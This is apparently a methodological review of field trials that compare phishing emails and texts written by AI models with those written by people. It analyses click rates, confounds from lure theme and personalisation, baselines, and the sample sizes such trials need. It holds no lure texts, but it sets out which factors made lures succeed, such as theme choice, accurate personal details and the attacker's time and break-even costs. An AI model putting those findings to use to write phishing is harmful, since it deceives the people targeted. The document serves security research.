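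Bethany and colleagues conclude that the model's emails can be as effective as the professional's, and sometimes more so. However, finding no clear difference doesn't prove that two sets of emails are equally good. To show that, researchers would choose a margin in advance, such as one percentage point, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within it. This interval extends to 2.5 points, beyond that example margin. The interval does make it unlikely that the professional's three emails were noticeably better overall than GPT-4's three.

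### One theme supplied the difference

GPT-4's emails drew about 55 more clicks than they would have at the professional's click rates, and 54 of those came from the eclipse email. In the other two themes combined, 13.1% of recipients clicked on the professional's emails and 13.0% on GPT-4's.

The gap for the eclipse lure is too large to be due to chance differences among recipients, and it appears among both supervisors and other employees. Among supervisors, 17.6% clicked on GPT-4's version and 9.8% on the professional's. Among other employees, the rates were 9.0% and 6.1%. Unless the two versions went out on different dates, GPT-4 wrote the better eclipse email.

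Part of its advantage came before anyone read the text. GPT-4's click rate over messages sent was 1.55 times the professional's, and this ratio is the product of two others:

1.55 = 1.12 (opened ÷ sent) × 1.39 (clicked ÷ opened)

Recipients were 12% more likely to open GPT-4's version, perhaps because its subject line was better, and those who opened it were 39% more likely to click.

The theme affected click rates far more than the writer did. The professional's click rates ranged from 4.5% for the job offer to 21.7% for the supervisor's request, a nearly fivefold difference, while changing the writer never altered a click rate by more than 55%. Differences between themes account for about 98% of the variation among the six click rates.

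A "theme" here includes the sender as well as the story, so the trial can't show whether people clicked because they cared about professional development or because they saw their supervisor's name. The follow-up questionnaire provides a little evidence. The 34 people who completed it, all of whom had entered data, rated several possible influences from 1 to 5. The email's internal address scored 4.77, its relevance to them 4.35 and its urgency 3.43. All six emails came from internal addresses, so both writers' emails had the feature that respondents rated most influential. Wording might matter more in an email from a stranger outside the university.

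Themes also worked differently on different employees. Of the 444 supervisors who received the job offer, 3 clicked on it (0.7%), compared with 5.3% of other staff. But 13.7% of supervisors clicked on the eclipse lure, compared with 7.5% of others. More than a third of all recipients held student jobs, and 14.1% of them clicked on the email they received. A company with few young part-time workers could therefore get different results from the same six emails.

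Since the theme has such a large effect, choosing it may be the most important decision a phishing writer makes. In this trial, neither the professional nor GPT-4 chose the theme. This design is right for comparing how well they write, but it doesn't measure any advantage either might have in working out what a particular group of people would click on.

### Nine thousand recipients but only three themes

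The interval from −0.1 to 2.5 points describes how much the result might vary if the university sent the same six emails to another 9,000 similar people. A developer or a government is more likely to want to know how a model would compare with a professional on untested themes. The trial has three observations for answering that question, one from each theme.

| Theme | GPT-4's click rate ÷ professional's | 95% interval, allowing only for chance among recipients | Natural logarithm of the ratio |
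|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 0.98 | 0.86 to 1.13 | −0.015 |
| Eclipse | 1.55 | 1.22 to 1.97 | 0.440 |
| Job offer | 1.08 | 0.78 to 1.49 | 0.079 |

The usual way to average ratios is to average their logarithms, so that doubling the click rate and halving it count as equally large changes. The three logarithms have a mean of 0.168, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.18. GPT-4's click rate was therefore 18% higher than the professional's on average, with each theme counted equally.

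The uncertainty in that average depends on how much the three values differ. Their standard deviation is 0.240, and dividing by the square root of three gives a standard error of 0.139. With thousands of observations, the 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors in each direction. With only three, the standard deviation is itself very uncertain, and the correct multiplier is 4.30:

0.168 ± 4.30 × 0.139 = −0.43 to 0.76

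Converted back into ratios, this is an interval from 0.65 to 2.15. On a new theme of the same general kind, the model's average performance could plausibly be anywhere from a third worse than the professional's to more than twice as good. Pooling all the recipients regardless of theme gives a ratio of 1.11 and a narrower interval, from 0.99 to 1.25.

An example from outside phishing helps explain the wider interval. Suppose a publisher wants to know which of two novelists readers prefer, and asks 9,000 people to each read one of six books, three by each novelist. The publisher would learn precisely how popular those six books are. But three books are a small sample of what a novelist can write, and recruiting more readers wouldn't enlarge that sample.

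GPT-4's real advantage probably differs between themes. If the true ratio were the same in every theme, chance would produce ratios as different as these only about once in 200 trials.

A better objection is that the researchers chose the three themes because similar attacks had worked at the university, rather than at random, so the interval applies at best to themes chosen in the same way. It also relies on the logarithms being roughly normally distributed, which nobody can check with three values. The figures of 0.65 and 2.15 are therefore approximate, but the other interval is clearly too narrow for generalising beyond these emails.

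Each writer also wrote only one text on each theme, so the trial can't distinguish skill at writing about events from one lucky draft.

A trial that tested only one theme could easily have reached a different conclusion. It would have found no difference between GPT-4 and the professional if it had used only the supervisor's request, and a 55% increase in clicks with GPT-4 if it had used only the eclipse. Either result would have come from more than 3,000 recipients, but researchers would have had no sign that another theme might produce a different one.

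### How editing changed the human baseline

After the professional and GPT-4 had each produced their emails, the researchers edited the professional's to match GPT-4's in sender, subject matter, degree of personalisation and urgency. They say the changes were minimal and preserved the writing style.

Having people and models write the same kinds of lure removes some confounding. If the professional had used recipients' names and GPT-4 had not, a difference in clicks could have come from the names alone. IBM's 2023 trial had a similar problem because its two emails had different themes.

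But the editing also means that the human arm no longer shows what the professional would have sent. Deciding how much pressure to put on a reader, and how personal to be, is part of writing a persuasive email. If the professional had kept the message calm to make it more believable, making it as urgent as GPT-4's might have raised the click rate by hurrying people or lowered it by making them suspicious. The paper doesn't list the changes, so readers can't tell whether they raised the baseline, lowered it or had no effect.

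The researchers adjusted the human emails to resemble GPT-4's, but not the reverse. The result is therefore best read as a comparison of wording between emails that share GPT-4's approach.

Researchers could avoid this in a future trial by agreeing on a specification before anyone starts writing. It would fix the sender, the subject line, the personal details available and the deadline. A reviewer who didn't know who had written each draft would return any that broke the rules. Alternatively, the researchers could send the unedited human emails as an extra arm and compare them with the edited ones to measure how much the editing mattered.

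### When each writer has a different theme

Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, tested model-written lures at three companies in Central Europe in spring 2024. The theme of the lures changed along with the writer, so either could account for a difference in click rates.

The researchers' email told employees that their account was blocked and asked them to set up an extra login step. The model's email invited employees to take a company survey. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then free to use, picked out topics from the company's public posts and wrote the introduction to the survey. The researchers chose the survey theme and added the logos, images and closing request, so the model's email was partly human work.

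Chance decided which employees received which email, and nobody received more than one. The table gives clicks over messages sent.

| Company | Researchers' account notice | Model's survey invitation | Model ÷ researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitality, 50–250 employees | 2 of 21 (9.5%) | 8 of 18 (44.4%) | 4.7 |
| Finance, about 1,500 employees | 12 of 567 (2.1%) | 125 of 589 (21.2%) | 10.0 |
| Manufacturing, over 30,000 employees | 936 of 17,751 (5.3%) | 499 of 17,753 (2.8%) | 0.53 |
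| All three | 950 of 18,339 (5.2%) | 632 of 18,360 (3.4%) | 0.66 |

At the finance company, the model's email drew ten times as many clicks per message as the researchers' email. At the manufacturer, it drew about half as many. The researchers' email did better overall only because the manufacturer's employees received 97% of the messages. Treating the companies as a sample of three, as with the themes at the university, gives an interval of 0.07 to 128 for the ratio of click rates, so the study can't show which writer was better.

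Weinz and colleagues set out to compare buttons with QR codes and, separately, to find out whether people would fall for a model's email at all. They didn't formally test the model's email against their own. The finance company's result doesn't show a tenfold advantage for AI, because one email used a survey as its lure and the other used an account warning.

The click rate for the survey lure varied much more between the two larger companies than the click rate for the account notice did. The survey's topic differed between the companies, and the email was in German at the finance company and in English at the manufacturer. The manufacturer also tailored its security training to employees' jobs. The trial used only one survey text per company, so it cannot separate these possible explanations.

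The button and QR-code emails were a much better match, because they had the same theme and text and differed only in how people reached the page. Among people who opened them, the click rates differed by 0.18 percentage points (95% interval −0.41 to 0.78). The interval lies within the researchers' one-point margin, so they could reasonably call the two methods equivalent. The comparison is weaker because nearly all the QR-code messages came from a historical control, a campaign the manufacturer had run three months earlier.

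### Hoxhunt's reversal between 2023 and 2025

Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has compared its own writers with AI several times. In early 2023, before the release of GPT-4, its staff and ChatGPT had one afternoon to write phishing emails from the same prompt. The company sent four human-written and four ChatGPT-written emails to 53,127 users in more than 100 countries. Of the users who received the human-written emails, 4.2% clicked, compared with 2.9% of those who received the ChatGPT-written ones.

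Hoxhunt made a good choice in using four pairs of emails, but it published only the totals. If the ratio of ChatGPT's click rate to the human one varied as much between pairs as it did between themes at the American university, its 95% interval would run from about 0.47 to 1.01. A human advantage would then be likely but not certain. Hoxhunt could settle this by releasing the click rates for all eight emails.

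Two years later, Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) announced that AI had overtaken the company's human experts.

| Round | Human click rate | AI click rate | AI compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 31% lower |
| November 2024 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 9% lower |
| March 2025 | 2.25% | 2.78% | 24% higher |

SecurityWeek presented early 2025 as the turning point for AI-written spear phishing. Hoxhunt called it AI's "Skynet Moment" and reported a 55% improvement relative to humans. That figure is the difference between 31% below the human result and 24% above it, so it should be 55 percentage points.

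Yet the click rate for AI-written phishing was slightly lower in March 2025 than in 2023. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) points out that the rate for human-written phishing nearly halved over the same period. If that rate had stayed at 4.2%, the AI rate would still have been 34% lower. Osterman Research suggests that people had become better at recognising human-written phishing, and notes that everyone tested had used Hoxhunt's training. In 2023 Hoxhunt had found click rates of over 14% among its less trained users and between 2% and 4% among experienced ones, so a change in the mix of users could also have lowered the rate for human-written phishing.

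Hoxhunt replaced simple ChatGPT prompts with a more elaborate AI agent after 2023, so it warns against comparing absolute click rates across years and prefers to compare human and AI results within each round. That comparison is sound if the two groups were randomly assigned and received their emails at the same time, but Hoxhunt doesn't report whether either condition was met. For example, some customers might have volunteered to try the agent, and their employees might have been easier or harder to fool.

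The last two rounds used the same kind of agent, so they are more comparable. The click rate for AI-written emails rose by about a third in those few months, while the rate for human-written emails barely changed. The agent sent 70,000 messages in each round, so chance differences among recipients probably don't explain the rise. The agent also wrote new emails to suit different users, so the result depends less on one or two unusually effective emails than the university trial's result did.

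However, the agent wrote some of the AI arm's lures from scratch and revised others that people had written. The report doesn't give the share of each or separate their results. Criminals may well use models in the same way, but this means we can't tell whether AI writes better lures than people do. The agent also knew each user's role and country, and it is unclear from the report whether the human writers used such details.

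The company has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the agent that won, which it advertises at the end of the report. It concluded that its customers should keep training their staff both in 2023, when the human writers won, and in 2025, when the agent did. The click rates may still be right, but this is a good reason to ask for the missing details before relying on them.

### Whether newer models would do better

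All the models named in these trials are far behind the leading models of late 2026. Hoxhunt doesn't name the model behind its agent, but no model available in March 2025 comes close to current systems. The trials can't show how well a current model would do, and there is little evidence about how much a better model improves a lure on a fixed theme.

In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Brachten (2025) describes a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services organisation, with emails written by GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. Brachten found no significant difference between the two models. This might mean that a fairly weak model already writes short emails well enough that extra ability adds little. But the two models are closely related and date from the same year, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that they were equal.

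The thesis also reports that AI-personalised emails got a significantly higher click rate than generic ones. This doesn't show how much the model's writing contributed, because the generic emails were a historical benchmark and were not personalised.

Two studies from 2026 didn't observe clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated model-written emails as more realistic than real phishing emails from an archive, with average scores of 4.17 and 3.77. Archived emails are a weak baseline for human-written phishing. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked participants what they would do with messages they knew were simulated, and it explicitly distinguishes choosing "open link" in a survey from actually clicking.

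Repeating the university trial with a current model would be useful, but the same design would again measure only wording. A stronger model's biggest advantage may be in choosing themes, since the theme affected click rates far more than the writer did. Researchers could test this by adding two arms in which the professional and the model each choose their own themes, using the same information about the organisation and the same list of forbidden topics. These arms would compare click rates when each both chooses the theme and writes the email, while the fixed-theme arms would still compare wording alone.

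## Trials of personalised lures

A writer who personalises phishing can choose a different theme for each recipient, so a trial of personalised lures tests the writer's research and judgement as well as the wording. A trial needs four arms to separate the effect of personal details from that of the author, with people and a model each writing both generic and personalised lures. The 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues had no personalised lures written by people. Czybik and colleagues sent all four kinds to employees of TU Braunschweig in a study presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026.

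### Four arms at one university

Of the 7,741 employees, 4,010 had public information online. Of these, 3,310 were randomly assigned a personalised lure written by a model, 100 a personalised lure written by a person, and 600 a generic lure. The remaining employees could receive only generic lures, and were randomly assigned one written by a person or one written by a model.

In the largest arm, small language models used public information about each recipient to write an email from an invented sender outside the university. The lures went out during working hours over two weeks.

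| Arm | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks over messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, personalised | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Human, personalised | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Model, generic | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Human, generic | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper concludes that model-written spear phishing "almost triples the click rate" of generic phishing, whoever writes the generic emails.

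### Whether personalisation "almost triples" clicks

The paper gives the increase as 2.74 times. That number matches the click rate for all personalised lures, including the hand-written ones, divided by the rate for all generic lures. Without the hand-written lures, which had the highest click rate in the trial, the ratio is 2.64.

The paper reports a 10.0% click rate for the model's personalised lures, but it divides those clicks by messages sent and the generic lures' clicks by messages delivered. Using messages delivered for both raises the personalised rate to 10.4%, so the paper slightly understates the effect.

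A bigger problem is that the arms contained different kinds of people. Everyone who received a personalised lure had public information online, but 86% of the generic lures went to people who had none. An appendix to the paper by Czybik and colleagues allows a fairer comparison by giving separate results for the 600 people with public information who were sent generic lures.

| Lure | People with public information | People without |
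|---|---|---|
| Model, personalised | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | |
| Human, personalised | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | |
| Model, generic | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) |
| Human, generic | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |
| Both generic lures | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) |

People with public information clicked on generic lures about 1.6 times as often as people without it, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.01). Unread mailboxes may explain some of the gap. The researchers collected some addresses from the web and guessed others from common names. Only 83% of the generic messages to people without public information arrived, compared with 91% for people with it. If the group without public information had more dead addresses, more of its working addresses may also have belonged to people who had left.

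The ratio of 2.64 therefore combines an effect of the lures with a difference between the people:

2.64 = 1.78 (personalised ÷ generic, same kind of people) × 1.48 (generic lures: people with public information ÷ everyone)

Only the 1.78 is evidence about the lures. The next table keeps to people with public information and separates the two generic lures.

| The model's personalised lures compared with | Ratio of click rates | 95% interval |
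|---|---|---|
| The model's generic lure | 1.52 | 0.96 to 2.41 |
| The human generic lure | 2.10 | 1.25 to 3.53 |
| Both generic lures together | 1.78 | 1.25 to 2.52 |

The personalised lures did better than the generic ones, with a click rate probably 1.25 to 2.5 times as high. "Almost triples" is above that range. The comparison with the model's own generic lure is the weakest because it rests on 18 clicks, and its interval just includes no difference.

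Even that depends on whether clicks are divided by messages sent or messages delivered. Over messages sent, the ratio between the model's personalised and generic lures is 1.66, with an interval from 1.05 to 2.63, which excludes 1, the value for no difference. The result over messages delivered differs because 96% of the personalised messages arrived but only 88% of the model's generic ones did. Random assignment should have spread dead addresses evenly between these groups, so something else must have stopped some of the generic messages. The spam filter is probably not the cause, since the university had set it to let the test through, and it flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers exposed it to them. Until the cause is found, it isn't clear which denominator is right.

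### What else differed between generic and personalised lures

The personalised emails were mostly conference invitations, collaboration proposals, seminar announcements or administrative messages. The generic lure written by a human was a password reset for the university's file-sharing service, and the one written by the model was a survey about internal communication. The personalised emails therefore differed from the generic ones in theme and apparent sender as well as in personal details, and any of these differences could have raised the click rate.

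The password reset was an especially weak comparison, because many employees had seen something like it in the 2024 training campaigns. An invitation to speak at a conference would have been new to them as a phishing test, even without personal details.

Different models also wrote the generic and personalised emails. GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the ones that wrote the personalised emails, wrote three drafts of the generic survey invitation, and the researchers chose the best. If the personalised lures really did better, they did so despite coming from weaker models, though those models had personal details and a free choice of theme, which GPT-4o lacked.

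The trial tested generic and personalised lures written by both humans and models, but other differences between the lures make it hard to separate the effect of personalisation from that of authorship. Among people with public information available about them, the click rate rose from 4.9% for the generic lure to 24.2% for personalised ones when humans wrote them, and from 6.8% to 10.4% when models did. The generic human lure was a worn-out template, while the personalised ones used a fresh academic invitation. GPT-4o wrote the generic model lure, and a smaller model wrote the personalised ones. These differences would produce a larger rise for the human-written lures even if personal details helped both authors equally.

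It would have helped a lot to have another arm that sent a conference invitation with no personal details to a few hundred people chosen at random from the same 4,010. If 9% of them had clicked, the personal details would have added very little to the model's 10.4%, but if only 4% had clicked, the details would have explained most of the result.

### More information, fewer clicks

The researchers split the people with public information into three groups of about equal size by the length of the profile the software had written about them. People in the group with the longest profiles were half as likely as the others to click on the model's personalised lures.

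| Length of profile | Model, personalised | Both generic lures | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.32 | 1.24 to 4.32 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.82 | 1.03 to 3.22 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.16 | 0.61 to 2.21 |

Czybik and colleagues attribute the lower click rate for long profiles to the models. They found that emails based on long profiles reused less of the profile and strayed further from its main topics, which made the personalisation vaguer. But these differences seem too small to halve the click rate. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a short or medium one. In the long-profile group, 70% of emails shared few or no main terms with the profile, against 65% in the short-profile group.

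Differences between the recipients may explain more. Profile length wasn't randomly assigned, and people with a lot of public information are likely to be established academics, who get unsolicited conference invitations every week and delete them. The results for the generic lures can't rule this out, because someone who is tired of invitations can still click on a password notice or a survey. A trial could settle this by randomly choosing whether the model gets all the available information about each person or only part of it.

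*Engineered Persuasion*, the survey in which participants knew the messages were simulated, similarly varied the amount of information about the recipient. GPT-4o wrote eight messages for each of 180 working adults in the United States. When the model had only the participant's workplace, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of messages. The figure was about 36% when the model also had their name and job title, and no higher when it had their duties too. It reached 43.0% when the model could mention a colleague and a shared project.

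Extra information helped in this study, but the participants had supplied it themselves, so it was correct. Software that collects details from the web can get them wrong or confuse two people with the same name. The participants' comments suggest that such errors matter. Of 329 remarks about personal details, 109 were negative, often because a message mentioned a duty the person didn't have or a team that didn't exist. This fits the idea that a few correct details may work better than many doubtful ones, but stated intentions can't show that the same thing happened in Braunschweig.

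### How strong the human baseline was

The senior researcher who wrote the 100 personalised lures specialised in phishing and security, and spent seven minutes on each, five reading about the recipient and two writing. Their click rate was 24.2% (95% interval about 17% to 34%). This was 2.33 times the rate for the model's personalised lures (interval 1.62 to 3.35), so chance variation among recipients doesn't explain the human lead.

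This is the best-matched comparison in the trial. The 100 recipients were drawn at random from the same population, and the researcher used the same invented senders and the same kind of public information, which led to similar topics. Each recipient also got a different text, so the interval accounts for variation in the quality of the drafts, unlike the interval for the expert arm of Heiding and colleagues' trial, where 24 people received the same email.

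The human baseline comes from one expert, so it doesn't reflect differences between writers. Another phishing researcher might have got 15% or 35% under the same limits, and a novice would probably have got less. The expert also knew that these emails were the benchmark for the model and may have tried harder as a result, though two minutes left little time for polishing. "One expert, seven minutes per target" would be a fairer description of the baseline than the paper's "human-authored spear phishing", which suggests a result about people in general.

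The researchers used language models that were weak even for their time. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), few enough to run on one graphics card. Using small models met the university's privacy requirements and imitated a criminal who avoids commercial services. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the human lead in this trial is weak evidence of how they would perform. SecurityWeek reported that in Hoxhunt's trials, AI went from trailing human writers to beating them in about two years.

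Czybik and colleagues reasonably treat their own model's result as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. They also describe the hand-written lures as an upper bound on what stronger models could achieve, but nothing in the trial supports this. An email written in two minutes is not as persuasive as an email can be, and a model might well write a better one. The 24.2% click rate for the hand-written lures is more useful as a baseline for testing a current model, ideally with the same time limit, new recipients and several human authors.

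### Clicks per message and clicks per hour

The human author got more clicks per message, which matters most to an attacker with few targets. If only 50 people have access to a company's payments, hand-written lures would get about 12 clicks at the Braunschweig rates, and the model's would get about five. Writing 50 emails by hand would take less than six hours, so a careful criminal would probably do that, or at least edit the model's drafts.

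Time limits how many personalised emails a person can write. Emails to all 3,310 people in the model's arm would have taken the researcher 386 hours at seven minutes each, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work. The software needed about 45 seconds of computing per email and ran unattended.

Computing time is cheap, so clicks per hour of human work is the fairer comparison. The researcher got 24 clicks in 11 hours and 40 minutes, or 2.1 an hour. The model's lures got 330 clicks, so they beat that rate if people spent less than about 160 hours building, running and checking the system.

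The paper doesn't report those hours, but Heiding and colleagues' system took about 260 to build. If the Braunschweig system had taken as long, its 330 clicks would come to 1.3 per hour of work, fewer than the researcher achieved by hand. The result would reverse with reuse, because a second campaign of the same size would raise the average to 2.5 if it needed no new development. The number of emails at which the two approaches break even is:

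emails = hours of building × human clicks per hour ÷ model's click rate

At the human rate of 2.06 clicks an hour, 260 hours of work would produce about 536 clicks. The model, with clicks on 10.0% of messages sent, would need about 5,400 emails to match that. A criminal who buys a finished tool would reach the break-even point almost at once, but someone who builds a system to attack a single firm of 200 people would never reach it.

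The break-even point also assumes that every click is equally valuable. An attacker who needs only one way into an organisation gains little from the hundredth click. If recipients act independently, 11 hand-written lures or 29 written by the model would give a 95% chance of at least one click. The hand-written lures would take 77 minutes of work, and the model's would take about 22 minutes of computing once the system existed. In a large organisation, the human author's higher click rate therefore matters very little to this kind of attacker. The main question is who could have set up such a system, which only an uplift trial can answer.

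### What the 2024 campaigns would have shown

TU Braunschweig's earlier campaigns allow a direct test of historical controls. In 2024 the university sent academic staff a password notice for Outlook, and 192 of 3,652 recipients clicked (5.3%). Other staff received one for the conferencing service Webex, and 182 of 2,607 clicked (7.0%). Both rates are percentages of messages delivered. The researchers could have used these records as their human baseline and sent only the model's personalised lures.

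| Human generic baseline | Click rate | Model's personalised lures ÷ baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 campaign, academic staff | 5.3% | 1.98 | 1.67 to 2.35 |
| 2024 campaign, other staff | 7.0% | 1.49 | 1.25 to 1.77 |
| Same weeks, all recipients | 4.1% | 2.52 | 1.99 to 3.20 |
| Same weeks, random sample of people with public information | 4.9% | 2.10 | 1.25 to 3.53 |

The last row is the sound comparison, and the academic campaign comes closer to it than the trial's own full generic arm. That makes some sense, since most people with a page about their work are probably academics. A concurrent control can evidently be worse than an older one if its members are less similar to the people who received the personalised lures.

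But nobody could have known this without running the random sample. A researcher who chose the other 2024 campaign, or averaged the two, would have reported a smaller effect. The narrow intervals in the two historical rows account only for chance, not for changes since 2024.

The old records would have been more misleading about the model's generic lure. Its click rate of 3.7% was close to the 4.1% for the human generic lure sent in the same weeks, and chance could easily explain the gap. Compared with the 2024 campaigns, it would have looked 29% or 46% worse than human writing, and either difference would have passed a routine significance test.

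Czybik and colleagues suggest that the fall in clicks since 2024 may reflect better awareness, and mention holidays and inactive accounts as other possible reasons. Using a different address list probably also contributed. Among people with public information, 4.9% clicked the generic lure written by a human, close to the 5.3% among academic staff about a year earlier.

### The Brigham Young University study

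In September 2026, news outlets in Utah reported that AI was better than people at personalised phishing. According to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, AI-generated messages "fooled people about 28% of the time", against 21% for human ones. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) gave the same figures and reported that cybersecurity students had sent the participants messages.

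*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), which a journal published in its current form in August 2026, measured whether people intended to click on a link, not whether they did. The researchers interviewed 25 people who had agreed to share details about their jobs, hobbies and social media posts, and showed them text messages printed on cards. The participants knew they would be judging messages written for them, but didn't know at first that the messages were simulated phishing. Each person ranked 12 cards from most to least likely to make them click, and marked the point above which they would intend to click.

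GPT-4 wrote six of the 12 messages and students wrote the other six, all from the same short instructions. The 99 students were taking courses in cybersecurity or deception and earned extra credit for writing up to four messages in about 15 minutes. The researchers discarded incomplete and unusable messages, which removed about a third of the students' work, and chose at random from the rest. The human baseline is therefore better than typical novice writing but still far from expert work.

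Participants put 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students' above their mark. The difference is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in GPT-4's. The two sources' average rankings differed by less than a fifth of a place. Francia and colleagues caution, in a conclusion the headlines omitted, that the study shows neither that GPT-4 was better nor that the two were equal.

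The links may have put the students at a disadvantage. Most of them typed a placeholder where the web address should go, and the researchers replaced it with a shortened link. Only one of GPT-4's messages needed this. Ten of the 25 participants said that shortened links made them suspicious, so part of the students' lower score could come from a detail they didn't choose. On the other hand, two-thirds of GPT-4's messages contained emojis, and six participants said emojis made a message less believable.

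The message's subject mattered more than its author, as it did in Bethany and colleagues' university trial. Participants marked 38% of job-related messages as ones they would click on, compared with 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about social media posts.

KSL reported that AI matched or outperformed humans in 80% of cases, but the figure is 72% by the paper's count of individual participants. GPT-4 did better with 12 of the 25 participants, the students did better with seven, and six were ties, so GPT-4 matched or beat the students with 18. Because ties count for both sides, the students also matched or beat GPT-4 with 13 participants, or 52%.

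KSL also reported that people are 2.3 times more likely to click on a message that mentions a coworker than on one from a generic organisation. This figure probably comes from *Engineered Persuasion*, a survey by members of the same team, which gives an odds ratio of 2.29 between the messages with the most and the least personal information. Odds are the share of people who would click divided by the share who wouldn't, so they grow faster than the share itself. The share who said they would click rose only 1.35 times, from 31.9% to 43.0%. Even if the comparison is between messages that named a coworker (47.3%) and those from a department or organisation (31.0%), the ratio is only 1.5. The survey included no human-written messages, so it can't show whether AI personalises better than people do.

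### A scam that unfolds in conversation

In another 2026 trial, the model outperformed people much more clearly, but the trial tested long conversations. Researchers at universities in India, Italy, Australia and Israel studied romance scams, in which a fraudster befriends someone by text message and eventually steers them towards a fake investment. WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) reports that a chatbot may be able to run most of a romance scam more effectively than a person. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that participants installed an app 46% of the time when a chatbot asked them to, and 18% of the time when a human did.

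Installing an app is an action, so this outcome is closer to real harm than the stated intentions in the Brigham Young studies. But the chatbot could adapt to each reply, whereas someone writing an email has to guess in advance what will interest the reader. A model could be much better than people at adapting to replies without being any better at guessing a reader's interests. The 18% is also a baseline for human conversation, so comparing a phishing email's click rate with it would make no sense.

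## How many recipients, lures and writers a trial needs

The comparisons of human-written and model-written lures described so far involved from 25 people to tens of thousands. How many people a new trial needs depends mainly on how small a difference its researchers want to detect. It also depends on whether they want to learn about a few particular emails, emails in general, or the people who write them.

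### Recipients needed to detect a difference

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a standard formula for comparing two proportions. They wrote for people who compare exam pass rates, but it works just as well for click rates:

recipients per arm = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

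Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the click rates the researchers expect in the two arms. The value of *z*₁ depends on the significance level, the risk of reporting a difference when none exists. At the usual 5%, allowing for errors in either direction, it is 1.96. The value of *z*₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting the expected difference if it is real. At the usual 80%, it is 0.84. The part in square brackets measures how much clicks vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

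For click rates of 10% and 12%, the calculation is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.02² = 7.84 × 489 ≈ 3,800

| Click rates over messages sent | Where the rates come from | Recipients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 12% and 54% | Adapted spam and the model's emails in the 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues | 16 |
| 10% and 12% | Invented | 3,800 |
| 4% and 5% | Invented | 6,700 |
| 10.92% and 12.15% | The professional and GPT-4 in the trial by Bethany and colleagues | 10,600 |

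Two arms of 3,800 recipients each would require almost the entire staff of TU Braunschweig. Bethany and colleagues had about 4,500 recipients per arm. If the true difference between their two sets of emails was as large as the one they observed, a trial of that size would detect it only about 45% of the time.

The figure of 16 is slightly too low because the formula's approximation is poor when the expected number of clicks in an arm is only two. A standard correction raises it to about 20, which is still fewer than the roughly 25 per arm that Heiding and colleagues had.

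Planning another trial around the gap between click rates of 12% and 54% would be a mistake. Naqvi and colleagues advise treating published effects as upper limits, because a small study tends to reach significance only when chance has exaggerated its result. They recommend planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice. With 16 people per arm, a trial would have about a 5% chance of detecting a difference between click rates of 10% and 12%, which is no higher than its chance of a false positive.

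The lure theme also affects how many recipients a trial needs. Detecting a one-fifth increase in the click rate takes about 10,300 recipients per arm if 4% click on the human-written lure, but only about 960 if 30% do. Researchers with a small organisation should therefore avoid themes that few people click on, though a theme that nearly everyone clicks on leaves little room for a model to raise the rate.

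Sending everyone both kinds of lure also reduces the number of recipients needed. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* sent each employee several lures, in random order and at random intervals. In the study of university staff by Hydari and colleagues, people who had clicked on one message were about 11 percentage points more likely to click on the next, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.11. At that correlation, distinguishing a 10% click rate from a 12% one takes about 3,400 people who each receive both lures, compared with about 7,700 who each receive one. Nearly all of this saving comes from using each person twice rather than from the correlation. But the first lure may make people warier of the second, so half of them should get the human-written one first.

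*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level, 0.5% instead of 5%, when a study makes a new claim about the effects of AI, because early false positives could mislead a young field. This would raise the 3,800 to about 6,500. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group, and a trial large enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points between texts will nearly always meet that size requirement.

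### Showing that a model is no worse than people

A claim that a model has caught up with human writers needs a non-inferiority test, because finding no significant difference doesn't show that two kinds of lure are equally good. Before the trial, researchers choose a margin, which is the largest shortfall in click rate they would still consider unimportant. They may call the model non-inferior only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the human click rate minus the model's lies below that margin.

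If the two true click rates are the same, the number of recipients for 80% power is:

recipients per arm = 7.84 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ margin²

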